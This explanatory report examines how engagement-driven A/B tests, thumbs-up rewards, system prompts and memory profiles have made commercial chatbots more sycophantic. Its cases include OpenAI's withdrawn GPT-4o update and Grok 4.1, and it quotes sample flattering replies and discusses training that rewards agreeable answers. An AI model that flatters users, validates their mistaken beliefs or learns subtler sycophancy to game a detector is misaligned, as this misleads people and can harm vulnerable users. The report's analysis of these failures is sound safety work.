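The same test can compare three kinds of thing, which differ a good deal in how easily a company can change them.

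| Under test | Cost of one more candidate | Time to take effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A training run and new safety tests | Days to months | Restore the old checkpoint and lose the new one's improvements |
| System prompt | A few lines of writing, plus checks | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text |
| Personality setting | Designing and testing an option | At once, when a user picks it | The user switches back, or the company changes the default |

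Because prompts take so little work to write, a company can test many more candidates over many more rounds, which makes the arithmetic above worrying. A new prompt can also change the behavior of several models on the same day, and outsiders may mistake the change for something the models learned in training.

A system prompt seems to have caused the clickbait endings that ChatGPT users complained about in March 2026, which hinted at a further tip users would get if they asked. Some people blamed reinforcement learning instead. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* describes a test in which the author asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without any system prompt, how to rake a yard. That question often drew such endings on the ChatGPT website, but none appeared in 450 runs, which makes a true rate above about 0.7% unlikely. On the website, the teasers had apparently appeared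 in several models at once. The author could still get them on 16 March but not on 17 March. OpenAI's release notes for 16 March announce an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduces "teaser-style phrasing".

The check is good evidence that the teasers depended on the system prompt, although training may have made the models readily follow such a prompt. It does not show why OpenAI chose the prompt. TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* describes the phrasing as designed to keep people in the conversation, but a prompt meant only to elicit useful follow-up suggestions might have had the same effect. Only OpenAI knows whether the teasers ever won an A/B test.

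OpenAI has been more open about another setting, how long its reasoning models think before answering. In January 2026, it lowered the default for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, and in February it lowered it slightly further after testing. The company says these changes are part of ongoing experiments to balance speed against answer quality. OpenAI thus used users' preferences to set how long the model reasoned, without retraining it.

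The January change also mistakenly lowered the "Extended" level, which is for people who want more thorough reasoning. A setting may take only minutes to reverse once someone notices the problem, but OpenAI didn't restore this one until 4 February, 25 days later.

### What a short test misses

A test that lasts a week or two can overstate or understate a change's long-term effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) distinguishes a novelty effect, in which people respond to a feature because it is new and then lose interest, from a primacy effect, in which the benefits become clear only later. Both effects are likely to make short tests favour a charming chatbot over a frank one. People can notice a playful tone in the first answer, but they may need weeks to learn that a frank chatbot's praise is worth having, just as Kirk and colleagues' participants took time to like the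 cold versions.

Averages can also hide severe effects on a few people. In 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told them that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

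A test arm of 10,000 users would contain about seven people from the 0.07%. If all seven became so absorbed in a new version that they opened the app every day instead of two days a week, they would add 35 active days to a total of perhaps 20,000, a rise of less than 0.2%. The analyst would see either no change or a very slight improvement.

Directly counting people with such signs would help, but only in a larger test. If the new version doubled their number from seven to 14, the difference would still be within the range expected from chance. A company would need roughly 34,000 users in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, which is more than enough. A test on 1% of them would include about 5,600 people with these signs.

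So for the largest companies, recording the right outcome is harder than getting enough users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the first strange emails from ChatGPT users reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, the company was looking for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A test of any size would have missed effects that OpenAI did not measure. Other effects, such as lost sleep or a friend who stops calling, never appear in a conversation.

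### Guardrail metrics and long holdouts

People who run online experiments have long known that it is dangerous to judge a change by a single metric. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a 2012 test at Bing in which longer ad headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. But covering the page with ads might also have raised revenue, so Bing also checked measures of users' experience, such as sessions per user. It adopted the headlines because those measures did not get significantly worse. Experimenters call a measure that must not get worse a guardrail metric.

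Bing's guardrail metric, sessions per user, works less well for chatbots because it is close to what a company focused on engagement already wants to increase. A useful guardrail would have to measure something that can get worse while use goes up, such as accuracy or sycophancy.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend combining several goals into one weighted score, the overall evaluation criterion. In the example with five candidates, the company could subtract half of each one's sycophancy score from its engagement score (both in standard deviations) and release the candidate with the highest result. On average, the winner would then be no more sycophantic than the others, and its lead on engagement would shrink by only 13%, from 1.16 standard deviations to 1.01. This result depends on an accurate measure of sycophancy and a weight that matches the correlation between the two scores.

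A guardrail is much weaker if it only blocks changes that cause a statistically significant decline. The increase from seven people to 14 would pass, because a test of that size can't distinguish a doubling from chance.

Offline tests can check every candidate for rare harms in the same difficult situations before any user encounters it, which a small live test cannot do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user may have delusions or mania. OpenAI built them around cases that its models had handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Monitoring can also catch problems after release. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had intended it to improve answer length, but automated monitoring found an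 increase in content flags.

None of these measures shows how people fare over time. *Measuring Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2020), a later chapter of Kohavi and colleagues' book, warns that the effects that matter may take months or years to accumulate. The usual remedy is a long holdout, in which a small random group keeps the old version for months after everyone else moves to the new one. A lasting difference between the groups is much better evidence of long-term effects than a difference in the first week.

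Users who leave can distort the results of a holdout, as they do measures of engagement depth. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, by Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, discusses this problem, called survivorship bias. An analyst can reduce it by counting everyone in the original groups, including users who left, but can't ask those users how they feel.

Chatbot companies also replace their models quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, so a six-month holdout would have lasted longer than the model under test. The company could instead test the selection process by giving a small group of users only updates that staff had chosen without usage data. After a year, comparing this group with other users would show the overall effect of choosing updates by engagement, but not which update caused it.

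### The live test of Grok 4.1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published a live preference result and a sycophancy score for the same model. From 1 to 14 November 2025, it quietly gave preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of the people using Grok on its website, its apps and X. During those two weeks it ran blind side-by-side comparisons on live traffic. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the new model won 64.78% of them against the previous production model.

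The announcement includes before-and-after answers to someone who misses their cat. The previous Grok offers sympathy and asks for a favourite memory. Grok 4.1 writes about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep, assures the user that they gave it a good life, and ends with a heart. Many people would find the second answer kinder, and it isn't sycophantic in the sense of hiding an unwelcome truth.

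The safety results look less favourable. For its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI measured how often the model went along with a wrong answer that the user suggested when asking a factual question, and how often it lied under pressure.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, thinking | Grok 4.1, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Sycophancy roughly tripled on this test. xAI had also trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and found that this helped, so the rate would presumably have been even higher without that training.

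The increase in sycophancy may have come from xAI's reinforcement learning before any user voted in the preference test. That training used other AI models as judges to improve the model's style and personality. xAI does not identify the "previous production model", so the 64.78% figure and the sycophancy rates may have different baselines. It also doesn't say whether it used the live test to choose between candidates or only to confirm a choice it had already made.

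The two documents show that a model can win a live vote comfortably while agreeing with users' mistakes more often than an earlier model did. A breakdown of the votes would let xAI check whether Grok 4.1 also won when the user had stated a false belief. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) later described a training remedy in which a language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward for answers that show it. The card lists sycophancy among the harmful propensities that concern the company.

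### Warmth and growth at OpenAI after GPT-5

GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, validated users less than its predecessor and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer, but that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. Within weeks, OpenAI made the model warmer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company's promise of small touches such as "Good question", which it distinguished from flattery. OpenAI also said that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. Personality updates should be checked this way, but the announcement gave no figures.

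In September, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and can switch a feature on for selected users. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the price as $1.1 billion. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), Statsig had already played "a central role" in how OpenAI shipped its products. Raji, Statsig's founder, had spent a decade at Meta and would lead product engineering for ChatGPT. The purchase shows how much OpenAI values experiments, but it doesn't show what OpenAI tests, because the same software can be used for a payment page or a chatbot's personality.

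In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial". By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Return visits were among the points in favour of HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released that month and soon withdrew.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message that four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users. Five successive 1% gains would reach that goal, so it gave teams a reason to look for small improvements in A/B tests.

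On 12 November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as "warmer by default" (*GPT-5.1*, 2025). In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has spilled coffee before a meeting and worries about looking like an idiot. GPT-5 reassures them, then suggests keeping a stain remover and a spare top at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking leaves out the practical tips and offers more reassurance, including that such mishaps make people more likable and that carrying on showed resilience. OpenAI picked these examples to advertise the change, so they may exaggerate it.

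The order of events suggests that the growth goal encouraged the warmer tone, but the evidence does not prove it. Work on GPT-5.1 may well have begun before the memo. OpenAI attributed the change to user feedback and reported no A/B test in which a warmer version beat a cooler one.

The release also let users choose between eight personalities, including Friendly, Candid, Efficient and Cynical, and OpenAI began testing separate controls for warmth and emoji with a limited number of people. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that every option had the same capabilities and differed only in style (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A menu lets someone who dislikes warmth avoid it even if most users prefer it. But people who never open the menu still get the company's default, and it can't stop users from picking the personality that is worst for them.

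TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* describes a December memo in which OpenAI's chief executive responded to competition by asking for more personalization, speed and reliability, and paused work on advertising and other projects. Business Today's *After code red, OpenAI sees 10% ChatGPT growth* (2026) reported the company's gains in February. Because so much changed at once, the contribution of the chatbot's personality can't be determined from the growth figure.

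OpenAI kept adjusting that personality, and not always towards warmth. In January 2026, it rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. In February, less than three weeks later, an update made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) promised fewer caveats and dead ends, and explained that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", which is a fair reason to rely on users' reactions. The February update suggests that those reactions, or the company's own judgment, can favour restraint, but OpenAI has not published the test results that would show which it followed.

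## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. This is the best-documented case of user ratings changing a released chatbot. OpenAI trained the updated model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then relied on an A/B test when deciding to release it.

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The other main source is a New York Times investigation from that November, for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI had the data but also a reputation to protect, and employees who lost an internal argument may remember it in their own favour. OpenAI's account and the Times's agree on the outline but differ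 on a few important points.

### The ingredients and the candidates

OpenAI says it tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates the result. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning.

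It isn't clear how new this use of thumbs ratings was. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI describes the update as introducing the signal. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs data for a couple of years but apparently not used it in this way before. But in its post of 29 April, OpenAI describes the ratings as something it already used to teach its models. Both accounts can be true if earlier versions learned from the ratings in another way, such as through the choice of fine-tuning examples, but OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy.

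According to the newspaper, engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test that followed, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI doesn't mention rival candidates or a return rate in its posts. It lists the usual measures in such tests (thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns) and reports that the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

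### The testers' objection

OpenAI's own experts talk to each new model before launch, a step the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some of these testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

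Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel and never wrote it into a formal test report. But if the employees are right, the people deciding on the launch could have known about sycophancy specifically, which is harder to dismiss than a vague unease.

OpenAI described the decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. Preferring many users' measured reactions to a few colleagues' taste is reasonable in itself, but the company oddly treated the experts' objection as unmeasurable. Staff could have given HH and the existing model the same few hundred prompts and counted the flattering answers.

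### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI wrote in its release note that subtle changes had made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", but did not mention thumbs ratings. Users began complaining at once. One mockingly asked about a café serving soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea "has potential". Willison shared a reply to a plan for selling excrement as a gag gift: "It's not just smart — it's genius." According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

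Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. Willison published leaked versions from before and after the change. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback and that the old line had not caused the sycophancy, although an employee had earlier written that the original system message had unintended effects.

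The rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) notes that free users got the old model back before paying users.

That old model was GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. It kept a revised system prompt on GG. However, OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that a prompt changes a model's answers less than post-training does.

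Hundreds of millions of people were using a version that Altman considered too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. They don't trace each case to a particular version, so the number caused by GG, or by flattery in any version, is unknown.

### How the main reward lost its hold

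Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Thumbs ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer normally earns 1 point more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes takes 0.4 points off that lead. With the starting shares and penalty weight from the earlier café example, the reward-tilting formula gives these results:

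| Changes included | Frank answer's lead | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 11% |
| All three | -0.2 | 39% |

Adding up the three separate increases would have predicted about 23%. A few extra flattering answers are easy to miss, so a team could accept each change in good faith and still be surprised by their combined effect.

It remains uncertain whether this happened at OpenAI. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, and it didn't explain how fresher data might have contributed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH found simply that training had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could test these explanations by retraining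 HH several times, leaving out one change each time, and comparing how often the resulting models flatter people, but it has published no such experiment.

GG fits neither explanation well. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, it can't have made the March version sycophantic, so something else must already have been pushing the model towards agreement. That may have been an earlier use of thumbs data, the preferences of paid annotators, or previous rounds of choosing versions by what users liked.

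### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, whereas the person with the cereal café had asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model copies the user's mood or views, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

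Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's omission is therefore hard to attribute to the problem being unknown or untestable.

The A/B test had a different weakness. Thumbs ratings were now used both to train the model and to judge it, so a better thumbs score in the test would partly show that the training had worked. Side-by-side votes and return visits were separate measurements, but flattery can also win votes and bring people back. All three measures could therefore favour HH even if the experiment was run correctly.

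It is harder to explain why so many people objected to a model that the test group had liked. The loudest critics were not a random sample of users, and shared screenshots may have exposed a pattern that people would not notice in a single pleasant conversation. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. That would fit users who gradually tire of praise, but the complaints arrived during the first weekend, so OpenAI did not need to measure satisfaction after several months to detect them. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether thumbs ratings or return visits fell before it withdrew the model, so the metrics may still have favoured HH on the day it was removed.

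### Whether one fix would have been enough

The update involved failures in both training and selection. A mix of rewards made the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI decided to release it after testers had objected.

HH would probably have flattered people less if OpenAI had left out the thumbs reward. But the company would still have chosen among several candidates by preference and return visits. As calculated earlier, selecting this way can raise sycophancy even when training doesn't reward it. GG was already too flattering before the April changes, which suggests that removing this one reward would not have been enough.

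If OpenAI had listened to the testers, it would have kept HH from the public with only a delay. But the other finalists were trained in similar ways and may have had the same problem, and the fallback was GG. Better selection alone could have prevented the embarrassing weekend, while leaving users with much the same model they had after the rollback. To do better, OpenAI needed to train a less sycophantic candidate and have a test that could identify it.

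Firmer conclusions would require figures that OpenAI has not published, including the weights on the rewards, the exact metrics and size of the A/B test, and the margin by which HH won. The employees reported the direction of the change in daily returns but not its size, so the lift could have been 0.2% or 5%. There is also no published sycophancy score for HH. Competition may explain some of this secrecy, though Meta published the weights and the lifts from its experiment with heart reactions.

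### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI made many commitments in its two posts. Its release notes up to August 2026 give a partial record of several of the smaller ones.

| Promise | Published record |
|---|---|
| Announce even subtle updates | Largely kept, with entries for small changes in tone and phrasing |
| Explain the known limitations of small updates | Kept for a voice update in June 2025, but absent from the notes on Instant models in January, February and May 2026 |
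| Add an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | No such test in the release notes |
| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept, with a wider choice from November 2025 |
| Seek broader public input on default behaviour | Partly kept, through public input to the Model Spec in September 2025 |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | No published measure or weight |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Nothing that outsiders can check |

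The most important promise was to add sycophancy tests to the release process, and OpenAI kept it for GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of the fast model's answers, a measurement missing in April. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

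The release notes list no retraining of GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5, so the comparison was probably with GG. If so, the version that OpenAI had called more balanced gave sycophantic responses three to four times as often as GPT-5.

Training a model against an imperfect sycophancy detector risks teaching it subtler sycophancy that the detector misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's release, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement on the blatant kind, but warns that users who don't notice it are in more danger. OpenAI's figures can't show whether sycophancy fell or just became subtler unless the grader used for testing detects sycophancy that the training reward missed.

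OpenAI's later system cards cover sycophancy less. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) describe ChatGPT's everyday models but give no sycophancy score. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on deception and mental health but none on sycophancy. The company may still run the tests privately, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether sycophancy has stayed low since GPT-5.

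OpenAI's testing for emotional reliance has become more thorough since May 2025, when it was still only a research project. That October, OpenAI added a test set for it as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. By 2026, the company was using simulated users in long conversations that changed in response to the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has a separate section on deception, another behaviour that the company had promised to consider before launches.

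OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. The company publishes system cards for models it releases, so they are a poor guide to how often it has held one back. But the August 2026 card describes a launch that is hard to reconcile with this commitment.

In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's messages violated OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

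This decision was better founded than the one in April 2025. OpenAI used the online experiments to look for harmful answers rather than popular ones, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still scored higher than a version from May, which scored 85.2%. But OpenAI did not publish how large an increase in harmful answers its experiments could have detected.

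## Memory and personalization

Most of the changes described so far affect all of a chatbot's users, or everyone in one group of a test. Personalization makes the same released model respond differently to different people.

### How information about a user reaches the model

The simplest form of memory is a list of sentences. During or after a chat, software picks out facts worth keeping, such as that the user is vegetarian, and stores them. When the user next opens a conversation, it pastes the list in ahead of the question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write this as

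prompt = [saved memories ‖ question]

where the bars mean that the two texts are joined. System prompts that users have extracted suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually work in roughly this way.

Years of old chats won't fit into a prompt, so a product may also use retrieval, which compares the new question with stored snippets of past conversations and adds only those that seem relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT looks for such context only when it is likely to improve an answer. In 2026, OpenAI began replacing its list of facts with a prose profile, which software writes in the background from the user's conversations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

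Custom instructions are guidance that users write themselves, such as "keep answers short". A personality preset, such as ChatGPT's Friendly or Candid, works without information about the user.

These features can all work without changing the model's weights. Suppose two people ask the same model whether a café that opens only at night is a good idea. One has memory switched off and gets a warning that night wages are high and customers are scarce. The other person's prompt begins with a saved note: "Has dreamed of running a night café for years. Resigned from her job last week." She gets congratulations on her courage and a discussion of the menu. The note made a congratulatory reply more likely, though nothing in it makes the café more likely to succeed. A note that she owns a building opposite a hospital would have justified a different answer.

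Training a chatbot with a reward model conditioned on a user's history does change the chatbot's weights. During training, the reward model scores each answer according to what that user seems to like.

Personalization can carry engagement into a chatbot's behaviour in three ways, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Way | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A profile in the prompt invites agreement | Experiments find this in most of the models tested | Commercial memory features have a similar effect in everyday use |
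| A company keeps memory features because they raise return visits | OpenAI looks at usage patterns when it tests new models | Return visits decided whether a memory feature stayed |
| Personalized conversations become training data | OpenAI's terms allow it, and researchers have trained a model on users' histories | This has made a released chatbot more agreeable |

### Context that invites agreement

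A model trained on approval may already tend to agree with people, and it can use a profile to work out what agreeing with a particular user would involve. In the simulations of training on user feedback, models used this kind of information to single out vulnerable users.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test how context affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile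 distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

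For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full chat history it came from, possibly in part because the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer. Unrelated conversations with no facts about the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the effect of chat history therefore doesn't depend on information about the user.

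When two of the models explained policy issues, however, having the student's history brought the explanations closer to the student's views only if the model could infer those views accurately.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of a user profile's content from the effect of adding text. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, designed to get a model to agree, and counted agreement as inappropriate when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. With the matching profile, the increase ranged from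 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. With 32,000 tokens of technical conversation between them, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than without any context. A product that inserts the profile next to every question may therefore increase agreement more than one that mentions the same facts once at the start of a long chat.

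### What memory systems leave out

A short memory of a conversation can do more harm than the full conversation if it omits what the chatbot said. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated chats in which a user holds a mistaken view and the chatbot corrects it. In one, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the chatbot explains that it pairs with thymine. A memory system that records only what the user believes will store the mistake without the correction.

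The researchers fed these chats into three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and then asked five models the questions behind the disputes. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly without context and measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for moral dilemmas:

| Model | Full chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
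| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where models switched answers on 1.5–5.7% of questions with the full chat and 4.3–14.4% with Mem0. The figures for moral dilemmas are high partly because the saved opinion was about the same dilemma as the question, which would seldom happen in ordinary use.

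Further tests support the explanation that the correction gets lost. With Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the assistant in the earlier chat had agreed with the user's moral view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had conceded the point. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted facts with a summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations. Much of the damage is therefore avoidable, at least in short chats. The researchers expect their summaries to work less well as histories grow, because they had no method for updating old ones.

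Profiles can also make models less accurate on questions with clear right answers. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, asked models questions about companies' financial filings and added invented user preferences that pointed towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49% for GPT-5.2, from 89% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 83% to 24% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the added information was neutral, all three scored 83%. Accuracy fell less, to 79%, 73% and 39%, when the preferences came from a memory tool rather than the user's prompt.

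PersistBench tested 18 models for sycophancy on 200 cases. Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was sycophantic. The median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5% of the cases and Gemini 3 Pro failed all of them. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but its failure rates don't show how often users encounter this problem.

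### OpenAI's position and the case for memory

In May 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. These experiments all came later, and together they make it likely that it does. They don't establish whether this is true of ChatGPT, because none of them used its built-in memory, which isn't available to researchers through the developer API. Newer models may also be less affected. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' study, although GPT-5.2 did poorly with Mem0.

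OpenAI could test directly whether memory affects sycophancy by switching memory off for a random group of consenting users and comparing their conversations with those of users who still have it on. It made a similar comparison of sycophancy using live answers from GPT-5.

Any such comparison should also count what users lose without memory. Memory helped when the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study had been right. With Mem0 or MemOS, GPT-5.2 corrected about 87% of its wrong answers to moral questions and about 40% of its wrong answers to science questions. A saved allergy or a list of current medicines could make an answer safer as well as more pleasant.

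Personalization can also make answers easier to use. In a sample of 5,000 ChatGPT users, 24% tended to want explanations that a beginner could follow and 60% wanted expert-level ones, so a single style would suit many of them badly. Someone who finds long paragraphs hard to read can ask for short ones once, in custom instructions, instead of in every chat. These accessibility benefits are plausible, but the experiments described here don't measure them for disabled users.

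Personalization can make a chatbot warmer without making it more agreeable. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares nine models and finds that personalized answers generally contain more emotional validation. But in open-ended personal advice, the models accepted the user's framing of the problem less often with personalization than without it.

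Filtering out harmful memories while keeping useful ones is difficult. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose wording was close enough to the question. The strictest threshold cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. Sycophancy barely changed when another model chose the memories. That makes sense, because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is highly relevant to a question about it. The model has to identify relevant memories without treating them as true just because they are relevant.

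### Memory and return visits

Memory might bring people back because someone whose chatbot has stored details about their projects, family and taste in food would have to start again with a competitor. OpenAI also offers a yearly recap, which requires both memory settings to be on and a minimum amount of activity, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. This gives people a small reason to keep memory on.

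There is no public evidence that OpenAI kept a memory feature because it increased return visits, and the company has published no separate test results for the memory changes in its April 2025 update. OpenAI advertises that memory saves users from repeating themselves, which would tend to shorten conversations. A company might drop the feature if it measured messages sent, but keep it if it measured the number of days users were active.

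An A/B test on retention could favour a memory system that remembers users' allergies or one that remembers which opinions they like to hear, if both bring people back.

### Training on users' histories

Unless people with personal accounts opt out, OpenAI may train on what ChatGPT remembers about them as well as on their chats.

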